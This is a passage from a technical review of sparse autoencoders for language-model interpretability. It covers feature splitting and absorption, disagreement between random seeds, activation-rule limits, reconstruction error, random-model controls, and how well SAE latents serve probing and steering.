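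Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of 49,152 decoder directions. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into directions for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

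The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the latents clearly share components. The Einstein latent is not atomic, but its parts may not fully account for it. Nearly half of the variance is unexplained, and that remainder could be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

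Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains why splitting doesn't stop once the dictionary is wide enough for the true features. If the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$ times the sum of activations, it shrinks each active latent's activation by $\lambda$. A token with two perpendicular latents active then has an error of $\lambda$ along each of them, or $1.41\lambda$ in total. Adding a latent that points along this error, with a small activation $a$, reduces the squared error by about $2 \times 1.41\lambda a$ but raises the penalty by only $2\lambda a$, so the loss falls. The same argument works for any two latents with different directions. An SAE with spare latents can therefore keep lowering its loss until one latent is enough for each token.

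The endpoint is one latent for each direction in which the data extend from the decoder bias, which can be a small number. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm. A language model's activation vectors combine many features in different proportions, so the endpoint would be close to one latent per token. The proof assumes an L1 penalty and ideal latent activations rather than ones computed by an encoder.

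### General latents with gaps

Some splitting is harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports separate latents for words that start with a lowercase L and words that start with an uppercase L, and someone who wants to detect the letter can use both. The paper also describes a problem that is harder to notice, called absorption, in which a general latent is inactive on particular cases that it should cover.

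A model might represent "starts with S" as one direction and the word "short" as a perpendicular one, so that the vector for "short" always contains both. An SAE could use one latent for each direction. It could also use one latent for every S word except "short" and a second latent, along the sum of the two directions, for "short" alone.

In a toy version of this problem, Chanin and colleagues made the general feature present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. Both solutions reconstruct these inputs perfectly, but absorption is sparser:

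| Solution | Average number of active latents | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for each feature | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 |
| Absorption | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 |

The trained SAE learned the second solution. When the features occurred independently, it recovered each one exactly.

The researchers looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B by giving it prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and taking the residual stream at the word "dog". They trained a linear classifier for each letter and compared it with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar. No SAE did as well as the classifiers. In one SAE, the best latent for S was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word.

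A latent for "short" was active instead of the S latent. Its cosine with the classifier's S direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's, but its activation was about five times the S latent's usual activation. It therefore added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the S latent usually did. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the S direction from it, switching it off had no significant effect, so the model was using the S direction, which the SAE had included in the "short" latent.

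Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or the sparsity did not eliminate it. A latent used to detect deception, for example, could therefore be right in every example a researcher inspects and still be inactive in a case that a more specific latent has absorbed.

Dorrell derives absorption from a more general condition. At any optimum of the L1 loss, two latents with an angle $\theta$ between them must satisfy

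$$-\cos\theta \in \left[\min \frac{z - \bar z}{\bar z},\ \max \frac{z - \bar z}{\bar z}\right]$$

Here $z$ is the second latent's activation, $\bar z$ is its average over all tokens, and the minimum and maximum are taken only over tokens where the first latent is inactive. If the first latent stands for dogs and the second for labradors, the labrador latent is inactive whenever the dog latent is, so $z = 0$ on all of those tokens and the interval contains only −1. The condition then requires a cosine of exactly 1, which would make the two latents identical, so a strict hierarchy of latents can't be optimal.

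Splitting avoids overlap between general and specific latents by giving each breed its own latent, and absorption avoids it by turning "dog" into "dog other than labrador". The lack of overlap in an SAE is therefore no evidence that the language model lacks hierarchies.

Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations of the condition on text like its training data. The test is lenient, because a single token on which the labrador latent is active without the dog latent can be enough to satisfy the condition. Violations appeared on French and German text and on code, so the condition could help detect when an SAE no longer fits the text it is applied to.

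### Too few or too many active latents

Researchers also choose how many latents can be active at once, and a wrong choice can change what the latents mean. Suppose three inputs are equally common: feature A alone (1, 0), feature B alone (0, 1), and both together (1, 1). A TopK SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. If the latents lie along the axes, the total squared error is 1, all of it on the input with both features. If the A latent turns to (0.85, 0.53), the error is 0.28 on A alone and 0.11 on both together, or about 0.38 in total. The A latent that gives the lower error therefore contains a lot of B, and the B latent is inactive when both features are present.

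If the SAE may use two latents, the axes reconstruct all three inputs exactly, but so do latents along (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1), which are both active even when only A is present. The TopK loss is zero in both cases, so it doesn't favour the correct directions. An L1 penalty would favour them, because the sum of activations over the three inputs is 4 with the axes and 5.1 with the alternative.

Chanin and colleagues found a matching pattern in the first-letter tests. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were rarely active on words that didn't start with their letter, but they missed many that did. With a high L0, they caught more of the right words but were also active on many wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. It also varied between letters, so an L0 that suits one feature can be wrong for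 another in the same layer.

### Training again with a different seed

If several dictionaries have equally low TopK loss, the one that training finds could depend on the random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two SAEs of 32,768 latents on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as a match if the encoder and decoder directions both led to that pairing, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

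Only 42% of the latents had a match. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% did. In a larger comparison of nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Wider dictionaries and more active latents lowered agreement, while longer training raised it.

The latents without a match were harder to explain on average, but some were clear. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 in a detection test. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responds to something else, and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.10. So a single SAE can miss properties that another SAE of the same size finds.

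Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and a tenth in at most 5%. This measure is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores encoder directions. The dictionaries were also half the size of theirs.

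The result depended on the activation rule. HierarchicalTopK, shown in the table, trains one dictionary to work with several values of $k$ at once. All the SAEs have 16,384 latents.

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Latents that reappear in at least 95% of SAEs | Latents that reappear in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
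| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed most, as one would expect if the penalty breaks ties between dictionaries. But they could agree and still be wrong, because the L1 penalty also favours absorption. Every seed could learn the same S latent that fails to fire on "short".

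The unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned fragments of words much more often. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the difference in how often they are active. Removing the unstable ones still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. Longer training didn't eliminate the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

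The same researchers suggest that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different directions within the same region of activation space. Curved features could cause this, since an SAE can place its latents anywhere along a curve. In a test with artificial data, they put 20 of 100 features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

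The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The space spanned by one seed's unstable latents also fits other seeds' unstable latents well, but its effective size is about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable latents. A random subspace of 450 to 500 dimensions would contain about 60% of any vector's squared length, so a good fit is less surprising than it would be for a plane. The researchers also say other mechanisms may contribute.

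SAE latents can score well on interpretability even when the language model has random weights. Checking whether latents reappear across seeds helps expose these cases. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents reappeared.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Similarities between latents in neighbouring layers may therefore partly reflect the SAEs' shared starting point.

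### What each activation rule can pick out

Different types of SAE also disagree because of their designs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hindupur and colleagues (2025) showed that an SAE's design builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged, which limit what it can detect.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out these limits for ReLU in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out a concept only if such a boundary separates all examples of the concept from everything else. Suppose a model represents cold, warm and hot as −1, 0 and 1 on a line. One latent can pick out hot, but any latent that is active for warm is also active for cold or hot. Two latents can identify warm together if one is active for warm and hot and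 the other for warm and cold. No group of ReLU latents can be jointly active for cold and hot but not for warm, because each latent that is active for both cold and hot is also active for warm. JumpReLU has the same limits, since its thresholds are also flat boundaries.

In a TopK SAE, latents compete, which allows other shapes. For example, a cold latent could have pre-activation $-t$, a hot latent $t$, and a warm latent a constant 0.5, where $t$ is the position on the line. If the SAE keeps only the largest, the warm latent is active at $t = 0$ and inactive at both ends. The disadvantage is that unrelated content in the text can activate another latent more strongly, which leaves the warm latent inactive even when the text describes a warm day.

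All three rules also prevent negative activations, so a variable that varies in both directions needs two latents. Dorrell cites a finding by Sun and colleagues (2025) that some latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 are active on 10% to 50% of tokens and come in pairs with opposite decoder directions. The pairs disappear under a rule that allows negative activations. Dorrell proves that an optimal L1 dictionary represents a single variable with such a pair if the variable is above its minimum more than half the time, and with one latent otherwise. Counting each latent in a pair as a feature would count one variable twice because of the activation rule.

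### When the true dictionary can be recovered

Suppose that activation vectors really are sparse sums from a fixed dictionary. Even then, an SAE can find the right answer only if that answer is unique. If two different sums of $k$ directions gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a sum of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero. The direction with the largest coefficient would have to be cancelled by the others. If no two directions have a cosine above $\mu$ in absolute value, the others can cancel at most a fraction $(2k-1)\mu$ of it. The answer is therefore unique if

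$$(2k - 1)\,\mu < 1$$

If no two features have a cosine above 0.1, this guarantees a unique answer for up to five active features. If two features have a cosine of 0.7, it guarantees a unique answer only when a single feature is active. These limits are for the worst case, and typical combinations with well over that number of active features can still have unique answers.

An SAE also has to find the dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Agarwal and colleagues (2016) for methods that alternate between estimating the activations and updating the dictionary. These methods recover both if they have enough data and start close to the true dictionary, among other assumptions, but nobody knows what the true dictionary is for a language model.

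Dorrell's condition requires no assumptions about how the data arose. Under this condition, an L1 dictionary can keep two features apart if each still varies over its full range when the other is absent. The features don't have to be independent, and those that exclude each other, such as "mammal" and "fish", can also stay separate. Because the condition is necessary but not sufficient, it can rule out a dictionary, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that training would find the right one.

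When researchers generate data from a known dictionary, SAE training often doesn't recover it. Choi and colleagues generated 768-dimensional vectors by combining about 60 random directions at a time, with no hierarchy among the directions. With 3,072 true directions, the average cosine between true and learned directions was 0.98 for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. With about 12,000, it fell to 0.37 for ReLU and 0.18 for TopK, where random directions would score about 0.14.

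Even an SAE with nearly the right directions can estimate their activations badly, because it has to compute them in one pass. In the ReLU SAE with 3,072 latents, the correlation between true and estimated activations was 0.83. When the researchers kept the same dictionary but optimized the activations for each input separately, the correlation rose to 0.98.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) reports a worse result from 256 features in 64 dimensions. None of 200 ReLU SAEs recovered the full dictionary, although they reconstructed the data almost perfectly. Absorption can't be the explanation, because recovery also failed without any hierarchy. The SAEs typically used 75 to 123 latents per input, counting even tiny activations, although each input contained only about eight features or fewer. With more active latents than dimensions, almost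 any dictionary can reconstruct a vector. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about SAEs that are actually sparse, but it confirms that low reconstruction error is no evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

### Remedies

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, address absorption. They order the latents and train nested parts of the dictionary, such as the first 1,000 latents and the first 4,000, to each reconstruct the activations on their own. If the first part contains the S latent but not the "short" latent, the S latent has to activate on "short" too. With both directions at strength 1, the first part's squared error on "short" is 2 if the S latent is inactive and 1 if it is active. Plascencia reports that in Bussmann and colleagues' tests on artificial hierarchies, ordinary SAEs absorbed general features and Matryoshka SAEs did so less.

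The nested loss can mix part of one feature into another feature's latent. In the toy example with frequencies of 25% and 5%, the best single direction for the first part is (0.97, 0.23) instead of (1, 0), so the S latent would contain some of "short". Matryoshka SAEs also don't stop the dictionary from depending on the random seed. Choi and colleagues grouped the latents of an image model's dictionary into clusters and compared the cluster sizes between runs, and the correlation for Matryoshka SAEs was only 0.22.

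Costa and colleagues instead changed the encoder to use matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects latents one at a time. It finds the latent that best fits the vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what remains. This helps when directions overlap. If "French" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0.6, 0.8), a one-pass encoder that projects the vector onto each decoder direction would give "dogs" a value of 0.6 on French text that doesn't mention dogs. Matching pursuit selects "French" first and subtracts it, which leaves zero, so it doesn't select "dogs".

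On images of handwritten digits, this method reconstructed the data better than four standard SAE types with the same number of active latents. It selected latents from coarse to fine, starting with ones that look like whole digits and then adding pen strokes. But it doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. If the dictionary contains the sum of the S and "short" directions, matching pursuit can reconstruct "short" in one step, while separate latents need two.

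In October 2026, Choi and colleagues proposed Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL). It replaces the encoder with an iterative algorithm that optimizes the activations for each token. It then corrects the shrinkage and penalizes latents that are active together and point in similar directions. Bricken and colleagues had deliberately avoided this kind of stronger search.

ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including those with about 12,000 features. On two language models and two image models, the average cosine between matched latents from different seeds was 0.84, and the correlation between their activations was 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six other types of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best alternative on each measure. Matching pursuit had nearly as high a cosine but a much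 lower correlation.

The researchers also tested how well the single best latent in each dictionary identifies a labelled property. For the text models, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect identification scores 1. The image scores use a different measure.

| Method | CLIP (images) | Pythia 160M (text) | GPT-2 small (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Matryoshka | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
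| Matching pursuit | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

For text, greater consistency made almost no difference to how useful the best latent was. ConSDL also takes more compute to train, and the researchers haven't tried it on models with billions of parameters.

In the artificial settings, methods that produced more similar dictionaries across seeds also recovered the true dictionary better, with a correlation of 0.90. Choi and colleagues take this as support for using consistency as a guide when the true dictionary is unknown. But their artificial features occurred independently, so absorption could not produce dictionaries that were consistent but wrong.

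A simpler way to get a stable dictionary is to combine several unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of SAEs from different seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The method requires training several SAEs to obtain one, and it can't correct errors they all share.

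None of these methods determines the number of latents. In a ConSDL dictionary for the image model CLIP, one latent responded to golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as wide, with more active latents, had six similar latents, for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept nearly the same retriever latent at both sizes, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. Across all four models, ConSDL latents that were consistent between seeds were more likely than those of ReLU or TopK SAEs to have several counterparts in the wider dictionary.

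## Reconstruction error and comparisons with simple baselines

Every learned dictionary's reconstruction leaves out part of the activation vector. The missing part could be noise, rare features that a larger dictionary would capture, or something that no sparse sum of directions can represent. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures the size of the missing part, but not which of these it contains or how much omitting it affects the language model.

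### Replacing the activation

To measure how much it matters, researchers run the language model, replace the activation vector at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the later layers continue from there. The model's next-token loss rises, and researchers usually report the result as the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

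Here $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss when something uninformative, such as zeros, replaces the activation vector. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.0, and it rises to 2.2 with the SAE's reconstruction and to 12 with zeros. The loss recovered is then 98%. If the average activation is used instead of zeros and the loss rises only to 7, the same SAE recovers 96%. Neither percentage shows how much the increase of 0.2 harms the model's predictions.

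Gao and colleagues reported in 2024 that their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4, compared with replacing the activations with zeros. But a more informative figure is that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place had the loss expected from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

They speculated that their error formula has a term that doesn't depend on dictionary size because activation vectors contain a component, such as random noise, whose structure is too dense for SAE latents to capture.

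### Dark matter

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear map could predict an SAE's reconstruction error vector from the original activation vector. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Two invented cases show why it is informative to test whether a linear map can predict an SAE's error from the activation. In the first, the SAE has no latent for French, so its error on French text includes the whole French component of the activation. A linear map can predict this part of the error exactly by projecting the activation onto the French direction. In the second case, the SAE has a French latent with a pre-activation of 3, but a TopK rule sometimes removes it because other latents are stronger. The error is then 0 on some texts and 3 on others, although the amount of French is the same.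 A linear map can't predict this error well because it depends on how strong the other latents are.

Depending on the SAE, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors. The error's size was easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this shrinkage could explain only part of the error. Shrinkage alone would have made the predicted error point in nearly the same direction as the activation, and their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

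Engels and colleagues use the term "nonlinear error" for the part of the error that the linear map can't predict. With the number of active latents fixed, it stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, so the improvement from larger dictionaries came from the linear part. In other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat with dictionary size. It also fell when more latents could be active, so it isn't a fixed property of the language model. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens.

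Several tests suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. The researchers took one Gemma SAE whose error was split about equally between the two parts and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small.

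Another test used a linear probe to predict the squared length of each part. This should work if features are perpendicular and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength $a$, because every feature present then adds $a^2$ to the squared length. The prediction was almost perfect for the activation vectors themselves but notably worse for the nonlinear error. However, features that vary in strength would also make the prediction worse, so a low score doesn't prove that linear features are absent.

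A weak encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. When the researchers kept the dictionary fixed and searched for better latents for each token, total FVU fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part barely changed. Curved features are another possible cause, which would fit Zaher and colleagues' finding that error falls more slowly in layers with higher curvature. The nonlinear part also contributes to the damage to the loss, since adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced that damage roughly in proportion to the part's size.

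### Errors that disturb the model

Two errors of the same size can affect the model very differently. Engels and colleagues report that Gurnee (2024) found that SAE errors increased the loss more than random errors of the same size. He called the SAE errors pathological because they seemed to disturb the model in some special way.

An error in a random direction is unusually harmless. Suppose an activation vector has 4,000 dimensions and later layers respond to only 400 of them. On average, a random error has a tenth of its squared length in those 400 dimensions. An error of the same length that lies entirely within them has ten times as much squared length there, even if it is not especially harmful in any other way.

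Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) and Lee and Heimersheim (2024) therefore moved the activation along the difference between two randomly chosen activation vectors, a direction in which real activations vary. Compared with these changes, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. The replies explain Gurnee's result, but they don't make the errors less harmful, and they are a reason to measure the loss as well as the FVU.

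### Overlap within the reconstruction

Even the part of an activation that an SAE does reconstruct can't generally be divided into independent contributions from each latent. For example, if two latents each have an activation of 1 and a decoder direction of length 1, the squared length of the sum of their contributions is 2 when the directions are perpendicular, 3 when their cosine similarity is 0.5, and 1 when it is −0.5. The difference from 2 depends on both latents, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

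Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure this with what they call effective interference:

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\;\overline{f_i f_j}$$

The bar means an average over all tokens. This average equals the share of tokens on which both latents are active, multiplied by the average product of their activations on those tokens. The values for three invented pairs show why cosine similarity alone is misleading:

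| Cosine similarity | Tokens with both active | Average product when both are active | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | – | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 4 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 4 | 0.08 |

The researchers trained several types of SAE on a middle layer of Pythia 160M. During training, the overall overlap between decoder directions rose, while effective interference fell from an early peak. In SAEs that had no bias and had to use the same direction for encoding and decoding, latents that were often active together became nearly perpendicular. Other pairs could keep overlapping because this rarely had any effect.

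In SAEs with separate encoder directions, by contrast, latents that were often active together tended to have decoder directions with positive overlap, but each latent's encoder direction was nearly perpendicular to the other's decoder direction, as in the earlier example of "French" and "dogs". Positive and negative interference in these SAEs together amounted to 40% to 50% of the reconstruction's squared length, and 15% to 25% remained after cancellation.

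When interference is large, a list of latents and their activations doesn't fully describe the reconstruction unless one also knows how the latents' directions overlap. Large interference is not necessarily a flaw, though. Costa and Tolooshams point out that their measure of interference doesn't show whether a reconstruction is accurate, whether its latents are meaningful, or whether they affect the model's behaviour.

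### Random models and random dictionaries

Low reconstruction error and clear descriptions are good evidence for an SAE only if they depend on something the language model or the SAE has learned. One control is to replace the language model with an untrained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The latents of these SAEs scored about as high on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained transformers, and other common quality measures were broadly similar.

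An untrained transformer still receives real text and gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can find a latent that is active only on "dog". Labeling it "dog" is correct, even though the model has learned nothing about dogs. Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, is a better way to expose such cases.

Another control keeps the trained language model but restricts what the SAE can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with three restricted versions. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with its encoder directions. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

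Besides reconstruction, the researchers tested how well descriptions predicted the latents' activity, and how well the single best latent could identify a labelled property such as sentiment. They also tested causal editing, for example by transferring latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
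|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Description accuracy (BatchTopK, L0 of 160) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Best single latent (BatchTopK, L0 of 225) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAEs scored closest to ordinary ones, but they are also the least random. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of about 0.02 with a given feature. A soft-frozen direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. The encoder can also learn freely. Soft-frozen SAEs can therefore learn a great deal, so their high scores don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

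The fully frozen versions, which are stricter controls, did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so learned directions do make a difference on those tests. On the test with the best single latent, however, freezing the decoder did not lower the score, and freezing the encoder lowered it by only 0.05 (guessing would score 0.50). Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary inflates this score. Among 73,728 random directions, the one closest to a given concept typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, more than four times the usual value for a random direction.

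The description test compares activating passages with random ones, so it has the same weakness as in the "Colorado" example.

The same researchers generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE tested explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in language, all four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them very common. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can miss nearly every feature and still reconstruct much of the data.

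Other tests can distinguish a learned dictionary from a random one. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used Gemma 2 9B to match mathematical statements across formal languages such as Lean 4 and Metamath. Comparing the SAE latents of two statements worked better than comparing their activation vectors when rare latents were given more weight than common ones. A random dictionary with the same size, sparsity and weighting did worse than the activation vectors on every task. Without the weighting, the learned latents also did worse than the activation vectors in 15 of 18 comparisons.

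### Probes

If SAE latents are the units in which a model stores concepts, they should help people detect those concepts. Researchers test this with a sparse probe, a classifier trained on the few latents whose average activations differ most between two sets of labelled texts. The usual alternative is logistic regression on the full activation vector.

Korznikov and colleagues cite a probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) among the negative results on SAEs. The study tested SAE probes in conditions where a good dictionary should be most useful: few labelled examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts. In each condition, logistic regression did better than SAE probes on average across the datasets. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler probes didn't consistently improve results. SAEs also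 helped reveal misleading correlations and poor labels in the data, but simpler methods could do the same.

An SAE can do worse than a supervised probe even if its decomposition is correct. Suppose a model has separate features for dogs, cats and horses, and an SAE finds all three exactly. If the task is to detect animals, the best single latent misses two of the three, whereas logistic regression can combine all three directions. The probe is also trained on labels for the task, while the SAE is trained without labels. In addition, all the information in an SAE's latents comes from the activation vector, and they lose whatever is in the reconstruction error.

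The results with few examples are stronger evidence against SAEs, because logistic regression has to estimate thousands of weights while an SAE probe only needs to find the right latent, if there is one. But finding it can be difficult in a large dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has 73,728 irrelevant latents, each active on a random tenth of texts. With three positive and three negative examples, about 54 of these latents would separate the two sets perfectly by chance. SAE probes could therefore do worse because the dictionary lacks latents for the tested concepts or because there are too few examples to identify them.

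Shi and colleagues grade evidence about a feature on a scale that runs from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe provides evidence near the bottom of this scale. To support claims near the top, researchers must change the feature and measure the effect. Whether an SAE does better or worse than other methods at detection therefore doesn't show whether it describes what the model computes with.

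### Steering

Steering is a more direct test of causal effects. Researchers add a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream while the model generates text, and check whether the text changes as intended. Makelov tested steering on a narrow task in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (2024). The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. SAE latents were about as good as directions found with labels for editing the model's answer.

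*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025), a broader comparison, tests whether a method can make Gemma 2 models write about a given topic and whether it can detect the topic in a text. Well-written prompts were the most reliable way to steer the models, closely followed by finetuning, and simple statistics of the activations were best for detection. SAEs did worse than these methods on both tasks.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. It reports that SAEs can steer about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning, if researchers choose and label the latents properly. The disagreement is therefore partly over what the benchmark measures, since a poor steering score can mean either that the dictionary has no suitable direction or that the method for choosing a latent didn't find it. For someone who only wants to control a model, a prompt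 may still be easier, because using an SAE also requires choosing a latent.

The choice is difficult because the texts that activate a latent don't reliably predict what it does to the output. For example, a latent that activates on French text may not make the model write French. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Arad and colleagues (2025) that some latents mainly capture patterns in the input while others have a clear effect on the output.

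Selecting latents by their correlation with the output doesn't solve this problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains that natural text can show how the output depends on activations only along the directions in which those activations vary on that text. Suppose latents A and B are always active together at the same strength, but only B affects the output. Both correlate equally with the output, yet removing A doesn't change it. No amount of ordinary text could reveal this difference, because A and B never occur separately in it.

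### The effects of removing a latent

For steering to work predictably, a latent should also have a similar effect each time. Hoang and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In each context where a latent was active, they removed it from the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how the scores for all possible next tokens changed. They measured the changes relative to the full reconstruction so that the SAE's usual error didn't affect them. This gave one vector of changes per context for each latent.

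The cosine similarity between these vectors is near 1 if the latent always promotes "France", and near 0 if it promotes "apple" in one context and "car" in another. Removing the latent always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction, so any variation in the vectors' direction must come from the later layers.

The researchers first studied latents that were active on at least 90% of prompts in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying an invented rule. They call these latents pointer-like. Many were important for the tasks. For example, removing nine latents from a TopK SAE lowered accuracy on a task with invented labels from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average.

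Few of these latents had a consistent effect on the output. The researchers analysed 239 cases across four tasks and three types of SAE. The effects shared a single direction in only three cases and lay within a small subspace in another three. They were diffuse in 74 cases and fitted none of these patterns in the remaining 159.

Latents that support copying should promote different words in different prompts, even if each latent has a clear function. A latent that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. This variation is therefore not evidence that the latent is meaningless, though it does mean that a fixed list of promoted words can't describe its effect.

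Latents for stable facts should be more consistent. To find some, the researchers used the city-and-country editing test described above. They analysed the selected latents with at least eight usable contexts:

| SAE type | Latents analysed | Effects with some low-dimensional structure | Effects along one shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 14.0% | 5 latents |
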